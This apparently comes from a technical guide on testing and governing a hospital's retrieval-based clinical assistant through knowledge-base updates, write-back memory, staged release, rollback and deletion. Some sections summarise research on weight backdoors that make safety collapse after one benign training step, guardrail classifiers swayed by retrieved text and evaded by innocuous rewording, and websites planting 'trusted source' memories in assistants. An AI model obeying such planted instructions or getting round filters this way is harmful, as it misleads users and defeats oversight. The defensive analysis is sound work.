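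An admission check that reads one passage at a time can't detect such combinations. Checking them all in advance is impossible, because there are about 3 × 10³⁹ ways to choose ten passages from 40,000. The hospital can instead check the sets that its retriever returns for a list of test questions. This check has to include old passages, since a new passage may complete an unsafe combination with them. For an agent that searches repeatedly, the check has to cover everything the agent has collected.

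The experiments by An and colleagues don't show how often harmless documents combine to produce unsafe answers. The researchers counted a set of documents as safe if no single document in it was unsafe, so some of the unsafe answers from "safe" sets may have come from combinations of documents.

Checking the documents together with the question helps, but a current classifier's output may depend mostly on the question. When Nawal and colleagues gave Llama Guard a harmful request and a page together, it flagged 86.1% of the pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. When they replaced the request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page, it flagged 35.0%. A user who asks for each document in innocent terms could therefore avoid most of the warnings.

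### Hair-Trigger Alignment

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved a much stronger result for updates to a model's weights: no test of a model's answers can guarantee that the model will remain safe after further training.

They begin with a set of forbidden question-answer pairs and call a model aligned if it never produces one. An update changes the weights θ by one step of training on some data V:

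θ′ = θ − α × (gradient of the error on V)

Here α is the step size, and the gradient shows how the error changes with each weight. The model is robust if it stays aligned for every step size. By the theorem, a model that is aligned before the update may not be robust, and even unlimited questions to the old model can't establish that it is.

Harmless documents can produce unsafe answers because two models can give the same answers with different weights, and so respond differently to the same training. For example, suppose two tiny models each multiply their input by two weights. Model A has weights 1 and 1, and model B has weights 10 and 0.1, so both return their input unchanged. Each then trains for one step on an example in which an input of 1 should give 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. Model A's weights become 1.1 and 1.1, so it returns 1.21 for an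 input of 1. Model B's become 10.01 and 1.1, so it returns about 11.

In a large network, someone can choose the weights so that one step produces a particular forbidden answer. According to Bakman and colleagues, a hidden layer with h units can conceal up to h − 1 forbidden pairs that all appear after a single step.

Bakman and colleagues also trained two small language models to behave this way. One altered version of Llama-3.2-3B gave safe responses to 95.4% of the harmful requests in a standard test. After one training step on 32 harmless examples, this fell to 8.5%. The ordinary version fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%. The effect depended on the training data, since a step on maths problems left the altered model at 92.3%. They built these models deliberately and don't claim that normal training produces them.

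The proof doesn't apply to a knowledge base update, because the weights stay the same. Models A and B would still give identical answers to every input, as would two language models that differ only in this way, whatever new passages their prompts contain. The impossibility of testing doesn't carry over either, because the hospital can build the new snapshot privately and see how the same model answers its questions before any user does. Testing is still difficult because there are too many possible questions to try, and the answers vary from run to run.

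Two models can give the same answers to every prompt built from the old snapshot but different answers to a prompt that contains a new passage. Safety results from the old snapshot therefore provide no guarantee for questions that the update can affect.

### Testing the whole system

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue in their position paper, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, that testing the model alone is not enough to tell whether a deployed system is aligned. For the hospital, this means sending harmful requests to the complete assistant, with the new snapshot, the real search settings, the usual instructions and filters, and the access rights of different users.

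The test requests have to include ones the documents were never meant to answer. If the hospital adds a guideline on treating overdoses, the tests should include requests for help in causing one. The retriever returns its ten best passages for any question, so a harmful request will pull in the guideline even if the committee never considered that use.

Staff seldom ask the assistant for help with a crime, so replaying logged questions gives almost no information about how it handles harmful requests. The hospital can test a separate list of, say, 1,000 harmful requests once. As long as the model and settings stay the same, it can then retest only the requests that each update could affect.

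Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish refusals made because a request is dangerous from those made because the documents don't contain the answer. With unrelated documents, more refusals were of the second kind. These refusals give little protection because the next update may add the missing document. The hospital should therefore record the reason for each refusal and retest those that depended on missing information.

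When a request produces a harmful answer, the staff can find the cause by repeating the request under the four conditions in the table above. If the model refuses until it receives the document containing the answer, restricting access to that document may be enough. If the model gives a harmful answer whichever related document it receives, removing one document won't solve the problem, and the hospital needs a safer model or a filter on the answers.

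Automatic judges differ in what they flag as harmful. In the study by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of answers about fraud, while WildGuard flagged 16.2%. Their averages across all topics were much closer, so a hospital that looked only at averages would miss this blind spot on fraud.

### What output filters add

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it, so it covers questions that nobody thought to ask in tests before release. It can also catch harmful details that came from the model's training rather than from a document.

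In Nawal and colleagues' main experiment, which had no output filter, 47.1% of the answers written with a page were harmful, compared with 28.7% of those written without one. When they used Llama Guard as an output filter, the figures were 5.1% and 3.6%. The filter removed most harmful answers, but they were still more common with retrieval than without it. The filter also blocked 21% to 25% of acceptable answers. All the test requests were harmful, so the share of acceptable answers blocked could be quite different for ordinary clinical questions, and the hospital should measure it on real questions from its log.

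Retrieved text can also mislead the filter. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding five documents changed the verdicts of filters on incoming questions in about 14% of cases, even when the questions were safe. Harmless Wikipedia text tended to push verdicts towards "safe", which reduced false alarms but could hide unsafe content. The hospital could have its output filter judge the question and answer without the passages, and compare its verdicts with those of a filter that also reads the passages.

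General filters also aren't designed to catch medical errors. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, so it may well pass a polite answer that gives ten times the correct dose. To catch overdoses, the hospital needs a separate program that compares every dose in an answer with the pharmacy's table of maximum doses.

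## Knowledge that the system writes for itself

Some systems store their answers in the knowledge base and retrieve them for later questions. This practice, known as write-back, adds text without anyone submitting a document. An output filter checks an answer only once, before it goes to the first user, so a mistake that the filter misses can reach many more people.

Other stores also grow through use. An assistant's conversation memory holds facts about a user, such as that a doctor wants to see children's doses per kilogram. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) distinguish two kinds of notes in an agent's memory: records of the agent's actions and their results, and the rules, summaries or procedures that the agent infers from those records. The agent can infer a wrong rule from an accurate record.

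### Why the earlier limits weaken

If the hospital's assistant stored every answer to the 20,000 questions it receives each month, it would add ten times as many passages as the staff add or change. A clinician who spent two minutes on each would need about 667 hours to read a month's worth. A list of permitted sources doesn't help, because it admits either everything the assistant writes or none of it.

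Comparing answers before and after an update requires two snapshots of the store, but this store would gain an entry about every two minutes. The hospital could copy it at midnight and test the copy, but the live store would have changed before the test finished. The test can also change the store: if the assistant saves its first answer to a question, its second may repeat it, which makes the answers look more stable than they are. Testers therefore have to stop the assistant from writing to the store during the test, as Wang and colleagues did in their evaluations.

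If the assistant keeps a separate memory for each of 500 staff members, the hospital has 500 slightly different knowledge bases. The assistant may pass a test with one nurse's memory and fail it with her colleague's. If it puts all of a user's saved facts into every prompt, each new fact changes the prompt for every question that user asks.

### The fixed-object argument

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes a general argument about systems that change in use:

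1. An evaluator receives a model, tests it and writes a report.
2. The report applies to the deployed model only if that is the model the evaluator tested.
3. A model that learns from its users changes after the test.
4. The report therefore describes a model that people no longer use.

The post's argument covers changes to weights and explicitly excludes retrieval and memory. An operator who finds a harmful document can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

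Being able to delete a note is a good answer to concerns about repair, but it doesn't keep the evaluation valid. The hospital tests a model together with a store, and that combination changes as soon as the assistant saves a note, so last month's test results no longer apply to the system in use.

People can read stored text, compare versions and remove parts, which makes faults much easier to trace. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed a single stored procedure from a shopping agent's memory, and the agent succeeded more often. The procedure had led it to keep clicking through to the next page of results instead of buying anything.

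But deleting the faulty entry may not be enough. Wang and colleagues point out that this leaves behind the records of every task the agent did while following that entry, and any rules the agent later inferred from those records. An operator has to find and delete these too.

The Oxford post suggests "drift bounds", which would trigger a new evaluation once a system has moved too far from its tested state. Text entries are easy to count, so the hospital could set a crude bound by retesting after every 500 new ones. But this would treat all entries alike, when a single wrong dose may do serious harm and 500 notes about preferred formatting may change nothing important.

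### A write-back gate, step by step

An operator can check each answer before storing it. Chinthala (2025), in *Bidirectional RAG*, describes a gate with three checks:

1. **Grounding.** A small model estimates, for each sentence of the answer, the probability that each retrieved document implies it. The software takes the highest probability for each sentence and averages these across the answer. The average must be at least 0.65.
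2. **Attribution.** The software calculates what share of the answer's citations point to documents that the system retrieved. The paper gives no pass mark.
3. **Novelty.** The software finds the stored document most similar to the answer and subtracts that similarity from 1. The result must be at least 0.10, which keeps out near-copies.

If the answer passes, the system adds it to the knowledge base, C. Otherwise C stays the same. The system also keeps notes on why it rejected answers and retrieves these notes for later questions. These notes are a second store of self-written text, and the paper describes no gate for them.

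Each check has a weakness that would matter for doses. If four sentences score 0.95 and a fifth, with an invented dose, scores 0.05, the average is 0.77 and the answer passes. Requiring every sentence to reach 0.65 would block the answer. The attribution check confirms that a cited document was on the list, but not that it supports the claim. The novelty check can block a correction. Vectors barely distinguish doses, so an answer that gives 5 mg may look like a copy of a stored answer that gives 10 mg.

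The most serious gap is that the retrieved documents can include earlier stored answers. An answer copied from one of them is fully grounded, even if the earlier answer was false.

Chinthala compared the gate with a fixed collection and with storing every answer. The tests used four datasets with 500 questions each, three runs per dataset and a model with 3 billion parameters:

| System | Coverage | Documents added | Citation F1 | Seconds per question |
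|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection | 20.3% | 0 | 58.3% | 31.9 |
| With the gate | 40.6% | 140 | 33.0% | 71.0 |
| Unchecked storage | 70.5% | 500 | 16.8% | 54.1 |

Coverage is the share of questions for which the search finds something close enough to count as relevant. Citation F1 measures the quality of the answers' citations. Compared with unchecked storage, the gate added 72% fewer documents and roughly doubled citation F1. Compared with writing nothing back, the gate doubled coverage but lowered citation F1 by 25 points and more than doubled the time per question.

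The coverage gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because a stored answer is naturally close to the question that produced it, whether or not it is true. Storing more text therefore raises coverage almost automatically. The average also combines very different results. The fixed collection covered 81.3% of programming questions and none of the questions in the other three datasets. On the programming questions, where the collection already had useful documents, the gate added only three points. On the others, many of the accepted answers were probably grounded in earlier answers or in documents that were too distant by the paper's own measure.

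Chinthala calls the method safe, but the paper doesn't report how accurate the answers are or what share of the stored text is false, and it doesn't test long-term drift. The results support using a gate if a system must write back, but they don't show that writing back is better than leaving the collection alone.

A later system, *LivingRAG* (2026), runs the novelty check first. Only 1,806 of 5,817 candidates passed it, so most never needed the slower grounding check. On one dataset, every candidate that reached the grounding check passed. The hospital should count how often each check rejects a candidate, because a check that never rejects any may have too low a threshold.

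Checking text at entry seems to work better than leaving the model to sort out bad text later. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested both on an invented pharmacology collection, which no model could have seen in training. Filtering at entry scored 96.6%, while Self-RAG, a method in which the model judges passages as it reads them, scored 80.2%. A model that has never seen the hospital's own protocols likewise can't use its training to notice an error in them.

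### How one mistake comes to look like several sources

Suppose three guideline passages give the correct dose of a rare antidote, 5 mg, and the assistant once wrote 50 mg and stored that answer. Each time someone asks about the dose, the assistant copies it from one of these passages at random and stores its answer as a new passage. The next answer has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, two of the five passages now give 50 mg, and the chance rises to 2 in 5. The chance of three wrong answers in a row is

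1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 = 5%

After that, four passages give 50 mg and only three give 5 mg.

This is the Pólya urn problem from probability. Averaged over many hospitals, the wrong dose's share of the store stays at 25%, because early runs of correct answers balance early runs of wrong ones. But each hospital's store settles at its own level, and in 12.5% of hospitals the wrong dose ends up in the majority. If the model gives its own text twice the weight of a guideline passage, this rises to 35%.

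Suppose seven of the ten passages retrieved for the hospital give the wrong dose, 50 mg. A certified vote then favours 50 mg by 7 to 3. That margin is enough to certify the wrong dose against any change to a single passage, even though all seven votes come from one mistake.

Real models don't copy at random, and a novelty check would block near-identical entries. But staff may ask about the antidote for a child, for a patient with kidney disease or alongside another drug, and the answers could all repeat the 50 mg figure in text that differs enough to pass the check.

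There is good evidence that models favour their own text. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had a model answer a question from web pages, expanded one of its answers into an article, gave the model that article as a source and repeated the process. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, with models from three families, the answers ended up essentially the same every time. Among questions that compare products, people or places, 3% had identical answers at the start and 23% did after one page was replaced. The answers did not converge in this way when the researchers added no self-written articles. The models also cited their own articles more often than the articles' share of the sources would predict, even after the researchers controlled for quality.

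Druck and Smith, who work at a marketing company, measured the variety of answers, not their accuracy. They left out factual questions because those should have only one answer, and they added no new human writing during the simulations. A hospital wants consistent answers about doses, so a loss of variety is less worrying than the finding that chance partly decided which answer survived. Nine runs of the same question about popular streamers on Twitch, a video site, ended with different lists. Agreement among answers from such a store is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

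### Errors in long-running memory

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested how much the rule for storing past work matters. One of their three agents writes code to answer clinicians' questions from patient records, another plans the path of a car, and the third identifies attacks on a computer network. Each began with a small memory and retrieved similar past tasks as examples. The table shows how often they succeeded:

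| What the agent stores | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that passes a strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was the worst choice for all three agents. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent tended to produce a similar output, including any errors. To isolate this effect, the researchers gave the driving agent the same examples with the correct paths filled in. Under the two looser rules, the gap between the ordinary agent and this corrected version widened over time.

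Using the language model's approval as the check helped a great deal with patient records, but the driving agent did worse than when it stored nothing. The strict check stands in for a human reviewer, but the researchers simulated it by comparing each output with the known answer. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the results in the last row are probably better than they would achieve. Most of the experiments also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

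Newer models have a related problem when they rewrite their notes. Zhang and colleagues took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They had the model condense the correct solutions into general lessons, updating the lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only ten of the 19. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated rewriting caused the failures.

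They then changed what the model could do at each update, using a larger stream of puzzles:

| How GPT-5.4 updates its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, and sees the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but never rewrites them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original solutions and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

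More capable agents that managed their own memory also got better and then worse. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With memory, it reached 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, a net gain of 8 points. Keeping the original records avoids the rewriting, but the records grow without limit.

Wang and colleagues tried a compromise in which the agent keeps its records, uses them to write advice for the current task, then discards the advice. Discarding the advice beat storing it in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. An old mistake can still return through the records of tasks the agent did while following bad advice. These experiments used simulated housework and online shopping, which, like Zhang and colleagues' puzzles, are very different from clinical guidelines. But guidelines contain the kind of detail that condensing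 tends to lose, such as the age or kidney function for which a dose applies.

### Entries planted by outsiders

Outsiders can also get text into the memory an assistant keeps about a user. Microsoft (2026) describes companies that put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations.

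Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were ordinary businesses, some of which offered health or financial advice. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons are freely available.

Microsoft gives no figure for how many of these attempts worked. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Microsoft sells an assistant and security products, so it has an interest in the subject, but the requests it collected are fairly direct evidence that companies are trying this.

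A planted memory affects only one user, so it is harder for an operator to find than a poisoned passage in a shared collection, which can affect everyone. Suppose a doctor clicks such a button on a drug maker's page, and her assistant starts to favour that company's products. The hospital's documents haven't changed, and a test run under anyone else's account would find nothing. The request also arrives in her own session, so the assistant may treat it as her wish.

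### Limits and what they cost

The hospital can keep generated text in a separate index and exclude it from searches about doses. Tests on the guideline snapshot then stay valid for dose questions, whatever the assistant writes elsewhere. However, those questions gain nothing from write-back, and staff have to mark them as dose questions, for example in a menu like the one for the paediatric guidelines.

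The system should also label every generated entry with its date, the user and the passages in the prompt that produced it. When the committee withdraws a guideline, the software can then delete every answer whose prompt included it. This can remove a lot of good text. If 5% of passages change each month and each prompt had ten passages, about 40% of stored answers will be linked to at least one passage that changed that month (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Tracking only the two passages that an answer cites would cut this to about 10%, but it would miss answers that relied on a passage without citing it.

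With these labels, the hospital can also forbid the assistant from using its own output as evidence. The grounding check would compare each new answer only with documents that people wrote, and a vote would count seven copies of one answer as a single source. The gate would then accept fewer answers, especially on subjects that the original documents barely cover. The software also has to leave stored answers out of the prompt, because they can influence the model even if it is forbidden to cite them.

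Expiry dates limit how long a mistake can last only if copies inherit them. Suppose saved answers expire after 30 days, and on day 29 the assistant repeats a wrong one, which is saved again. If the copy gets a fresh date, the error can survive indefinitely, so the copy should expire with the entry it came from. The drawback of expiry dates is that correct answers expire too.

Deleting entries that the agent seldom retrieves often does little harm to accuracy. With the strict check, Xiong and colleagues cut the patient-records agent's memory from 1,012 entries to 302 this way, and accuracy stayed at about 39%. But a frequently repeated error would survive this rule. Deleting entries that had led to poor results raised accuracy to 42.7%. When a language model judged the results, however, the same method lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. A hospital that wants to investigate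 incidents could archive old entries where the retriever can't reach them. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) lists archiving among the alternatives to deletion, though archived notes about patients or staff still need protection.

The same survey describes holding back a conflicting entry until someone confirms it. The hospital could require this for any entry meant to last. If its gate accepted 28% of answers, as Chinthala's did, staff would have to confirm 5,600 entries a month, or about 187 hours of reading. Confirming only the 15% that concern doses, warnings and other risky subjects would take 28 hours. For personal memory, the assistant could show each proposed fact to the user before saving it. Users would then see a request to trust a drug maker, if they read the message instead of dismissing it.

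Finally, the hospital can empty the generated stores on a schedule. Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories, delete suspicious ones and clear the memory periodically. A monthly reset returns the assistant to the state the staff tested but keeps the current guidelines, whereas restoring an earlier snapshot of the documents would also revert the guidelines. The reset also discards everything useful the assistant has learned. It must also delete the records of past tasks, or the agent may infer the same faulty rules from them again.

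For clinical answers, the hospital has little reason to accept these drawbacks, because it already has a committee that writes its guidelines. It can turn off write-back and let staff choose their preferences from a fixed menu. With 12 departments, three answer lengths and two ways of showing doses, there are 72 possible memories, few enough to test them all. Doctors would then have to repeat anything that isn't on the menu in each conversation, because the assistant wouldn't save it.

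## Staged release, reversal and the sum of small updates

With write-back turned off, the hospital's assistant changes only when the staff release a new snapshot. They can release it in stages, so that few people see a mistake before someone notices it, and keep the old snapshot in case they need to restore it.

### Releasing a snapshot in stages

For a monthly update, the stages could be:

1. **Build.** The staff build the new snapshot beside the old one and then freeze it.
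2. **Test offline.** They run the tests from the earlier sections.
3. **Run unseen.** The old snapshot answers users' questions, and the new one answers the same questions without anyone seeing the result.
4. **Release to a few.** The new snapshot answers, say, 5% of users.
5. **Switch or return.** Everyone moves to the new snapshot, or those few users go back to the old one.

For the offline stage, Xu and colleagues recommend testing at the module, component and system levels. With a new embedding model, the staff would first check the vectors, then whether the search finds the relevant passages, and finally whether the answers are correct. Testing the parts separately makes a fault easier to locate, but parts that pass their own tests can still produce bad answers together.

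Live questions can reveal faults that the test questions missed. In one week, the assistant receives about 4,700 of its 20,000 monthly questions, and 5% of users ask about 230 of them. The table shows the chance that a fault comes up at least once:

| The fault affects | Unseen run, one week | 5% of users, one week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question in 100 | almost 100% | 90% |
| 1 question in 1,000 | 99% | 21% |
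| 3 questions a month | 50% | 3% |

Someone still has to notice faults during a staged release. Nobody reads most of the new answers in an unseen run, so software has to pick out the ones that differ from the old answers. The release to 5% of users is a poor test of rare errors, but it shows how people react to the new answers. An unseen run can't show this, because users see only the old answers and ask their follow-up questions about those. Neither stage catches harm that takes a long time to appear. If the model gives a dose that is slightly too high for patients with weak kidneys, the damage may show up in blood tests only weeks after the full release.

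A partial release works well for a new embedding model or a new way of splitting documents, but a dose correction should reach everyone at once. If an update that halves a maximum dose were released in stages, some doctors would see 5 mg for a week while their colleagues still saw 10 mg.

The staff should decide beforehand what will stop a release, such as slow replies, a jump in complaints or a single dose above the pharmacy's maximum. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that someone must have explicit authority to stop the release, and that the new version must not change itself during the trial.

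Repeatedly checking a statistical limit makes it unreliable. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, study updates to a model's weights. The developer declares in advance which questions an update may affect, and the test counts changed answers to all other questions. In a simulation with a limit of 2%, they recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence bound after every five answers. This method wrongly passed 33% of updates whose true rate of changed answers was exactly at the limit. A test designed for constant checking wrongly passed 3.3%. It can pass an update after only 172 questions if the update changes nothing outside its declared area.

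The method needs no correct answers, so the hospital could use it during the unseen run. But it works best on short, definite answers. In open-ended chat, processing the questions in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses, and no update passed the test. The hospital could apply the test to the doses in the answers instead of the full text.

### What a rollback needs

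A rollback returns the assistant to an earlier snapshot. Restoring only the documents isn't enough, because other parts have to match them:

| Part | What can happen if it doesn't match |
|---|---|
| Embedding model and index | The search compares incompatible vectors and returns irrelevant passages |
| Word counts for keyword search | Passages change rank |
| Labels and access rights | Filters hide passages or show them to the wrong users |
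| Prompt template | The prompt refers to a date or label that the old passages lack |

Storing the vectors along with the documents takes little space. With 768 numbers per passage and four bytes per number, the vectors for 40,000 passages take about 123 megabytes, so a year of monthly indexes would take about 1.5 gigabytes. An operator that keeps only the documents has to recompute the vectors to restore an earlier index. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an approach of this kind, in which a version number on each passage lets the operator restore the earlier text from its source. The operator can't recompute the old vectors if the supplier has retired the embedding model that produced them.

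The restored parts can also fail to match each other. *ChronoMem* (2026) presents a rollback system for an agent's memory that restores the stored notes first and then updates the search index on a "best-effort" basis. If the index update fails, the agent may search an index of notes that no longer exist. The hospital can check for this by replaying its 3,000 logged questions on the restored snapshot, which should produce the same top-ten lists as before. Lonkar likewise treats rollback as a procedure that operators must test in advance.

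Some data should stay current during a rollback, such as the pharmacy's table of maximum doses. If that table were rolled back too, the output filter would accept the old 10 mg dose again. The staff should also reapply any deletions and withdrawals of access rights, or the rollback could restore a patient's details that the hospital had promised to erase.

### Deleting every copy

Vector databases seem to handle the simplest kind of deletion well. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted a record in each of 270 trials on five systems, and the record never reappeared among the top 40 results. They also argue that a deleted record leaves a detectable trace, because the remaining results shift. This evidence is weak, because removing the top passage from a list of five always brings in another one, even if the deletion is perfect, and in their main comparison they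 removed passages that weren't on the list.

Copies of withdrawn text are a bigger problem. Suppose the assistant stores its answers to common questions so that it can reply faster. If the committee withdraws a dosing protocol, the search no longer finds it, but the stored answer still gives 10 mg. The text may also survive in a summary, a log or an agent's notes. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, most systems "forget" by making old notes less likely to appear, so the right question can still retrieve them. Even when a user deletes a note, summaries made from it usually remain.

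*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives this remedy: find everything derived from the document, mark it as invalid, remove the cached copies, and rebuild the rest from permitted sources. It also recommends testing deletion separately from the system's usual tasks, since a task can succeed while a deleted fact still influences the answer. The hospital could add a document about an invented drug to a test copy of the assistant, ask about the drug until the answers reach every cache and summary, then delete the document and ask for the dose again. The model can't know the drug from training, so if the assistant still gives the correct dose, it must be using a leftover copy.

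Deletion is harder when the knowledge base includes a graph of facts extracted from the documents. If a language model has merged several documents into one description, removing one document's share requires rewriting that description. *Lightfoot* (Allu, 2026) reviewed 17 open-source systems of this kind. Only five could delete a document, and none documented or tested whether the result matched a graph built without that document.

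Allu's own system derives each record from individual passages and avoids merged descriptions. It deleted 10% of the documents from a collection of 11,402 passages in 14 seconds without calling a language model, and the result was identical to a fresh build. LightRAG needed 2,187 model calls and 3.7 hours for the same deletion. HippoRAG 2 matched a fresh build on that collection, but on one with many similar names it had 565 fewer links than a fresh build, because it stores only a limited number of similar names for each name and doesn't replace the ones that are deleted. Drug names are often similar too, so a hospital with such a graph should compare it with a fresh build after a deletion.

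### Withdrawn research

AI systems often keep using papers that journals have retracted as wrong or fraudulent. *AI misuse of retracted literature* put 93 questions about retracted stem-cell papers to three chatbots. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question, so DeepSeek's low count doesn't necessarily mean it was more careful.

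Asking a model whether a paper is still valid is unreliable. Thelwall's *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three open models on 161 well-known retracted papers. Working offline from the title and abstract, the models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. In an earlier test, described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, ChatGPT wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 articles that were retracted or under question, and none mentioned the retractions or concerns.

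The hospital therefore has to track withdrawals itself. Software can check each guideline's citations against a list of retractions. A guideline may still be correct without the retracted paper, so someone has to decide whether its advice stands. After removing a document, the staff should check that the assistant no longer gives the withdrawn advice.

### What rollback can't undo

A rollback changes future answers but not what people did with earlier ones. If a doctor has prescribed the wrong dose, someone still has to contact her. Suppose a bad passage was live in a hospital's knowledge base for three days, and staff asked 2,000 questions in that time. If the log records which passages went into each prompt, as Xu and colleagues recommend, the hospital can find the few answers that used the bad one and call the people who received them. Otherwise, it would have to warn everyone who had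 asked a question. *LiveVectorLake*, a system by Prajapati (2026), keeps the full history of a knowledge base beside the current version, so investigators can search it as it stood on a given day. They can't use either record to find a dose that someone copied into a patient's record or repeated to a colleague.

A quick rollback can also cause harm. If the monthly update contains one bad passage and twelve dose corrections, going back to the old snapshot removes all thirteen. The hospital could instead remove only the bad passage, or restore the old snapshot and reapply the corrections. Either way, it creates a snapshot nobody has tested, so staff should at least rerun the tests for the affected questions. Smaller updates would make this problem rarer, but they also mean more release decisions, each of which can go wrong.

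### Twelve small losses

Suppose the hospital accepts any update that loses less than one point of accuracy from the previous snapshot. Twelve monthly updates that each lose 0.95 points would all meet this limit, but together they would lower accuracy from 80% to 68.6%. A non-inferiority test would usually block updates so close to the margin. But with enough test questions, updates that lose half a point would usually pass, and twelve of those would lose six points. The total loss can therefore exceed the margin even when each update stays within it.

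Unwanted changes to answers add up in the same way. Any answer that differs between the first and last snapshots must have changed in at least one update, so the total share of changed answers is at most

ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

where ℓᵢ is the share that update i changes. Usama and Qadir prove this for questions that none of the updates was supposed to affect. The true total is lower if the updates change the same questions or some answers change back. But if each update may change up to 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer rules anything out.

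Drug researchers call such a gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software, with a margin of five points for each update. In one simulation, the developer proposed versions that slowly got worse. In another, the versions improved at first and then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the average share of ill patients that the final version detected:

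| Each new version must hold up against | Slowly worsening versions | Versions that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 79% | 70% |
| The latest approved version | 72% | 80% |
| The first version | 78% | 75% |
| Every approved version so far | 78% | 80% |

Comparing each version only with the latest one allowed a slow decline. Comparing it only with the first version prevented the decline but didn't protect later improvements, because a version could lose most of them and still match a weak first version. Comparing it with every approved version worked well in both cases, though that rule also had a stricter limit on statistical errors.

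### Choosing a fixed reference

The hospital could compare every update with its January snapshot as well as with the previous snapshot. But in the January comparison, every wanted correction made since then counts as a change, so excess answer churn will rise even if all the updates are good.

Corrections can hide newly wrong answers in an overall accuracy score. Suppose the right answers to 100 of 1,000 test questions have changed since January, so the January snapshot now gets those 100 wrong. The current snapshot could get all 100 right, get wrong 100 others that the January snapshot got right, and still have the same score. The staff should therefore compare the two snapshots only on the 900 questions whose right answers haven't changed, and test the corrections separately.

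That set shrinks over time, so the hospital eventually needs a new reference. If it simply adopted the current snapshot, it would also accept all the losses up to that point and start counting from zero. Lonkar requires a "bridge test", which limits how much worse the new reference may be than the old one. The total possible loss since the original reference is then at most

current margin + the sum of the bridge margins

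With a current margin of 2 points and three replacements at 1 point each, the limit is 5 points. The sum is valid only if every comparison uses the same measure and the same kinds of questions. Lonkar proves the limit mathematically but hasn't tried the procedure on a real system.

### False alarms

Frequent testing also blocks good updates. If a test has a 5% chance of blocking a harmless update, the chance that it blocks at least one of twelve is

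1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

assuming that the results are independent. With weekly updates, this rises to 93% over a year.

The same arithmetic applies to harmful updates. If each update is just beyond the margin and has a 5% chance of passing, there is also a 46% chance that at least one of twelve passes. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) found in simulations that this risk keeps growing even when each check has a confidence level of 99.5%. An operator can instead divide a total error allowance among the updates. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, the hospital could allow 0.42% for each of the twelve, but it would then need more test questions or block more good updates.

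A second test on fresh questions reduces false alarms. If an update is blocked only after failing both tests, a harmless one has a 0.25% chance of being blocked, and the chance of blocking at least one of twelve harmless updates is 3%. But a harmful update with a 20% chance of passing a single test has a 36% chance of passing at least one of two, so the hospital should plan the second test from the start.

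### A change budget and full review

A cumulative change budget limits the total change since the last full review. For example, the hospital could allow a total loss of 3 points on questions whose right answers haven't changed. It could also set a separate limit for children's doses, so that gains elsewhere can't hide a loss there.

The staff should measure the total loss directly against the reference snapshot, because adding up the possible loss from each update would exaggerate it. If none of the twelve updates did any harm but each test could rule out only losses above one point, the sum would still be 12 points. When the data can no longer rule out a total loss of 3 points, the next routine update has to wait for a full review.

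A budget measures only what the tests cover, so other events should also lead to a full review:

- The supplier replaces the language model.
- The assistant gets a new group of users or a new subject.
- A wrong answer seriously harms someone.
- Most of the original passages have changed. At 5% a month, chosen at random, half will have changed after 13 or 14 months.
- A fixed period has passed. Feng and colleagues suggest a thorough expert analysis every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

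When people start asking different questions, the hospital may only need to add new test questions. Xu and colleagues give the example of adding some when fewer than 85% of live questions closely resemble one in the test set. But if the unfamiliar questions show that doctors now use the assistant for a new purpose, the hospital should do a full review.

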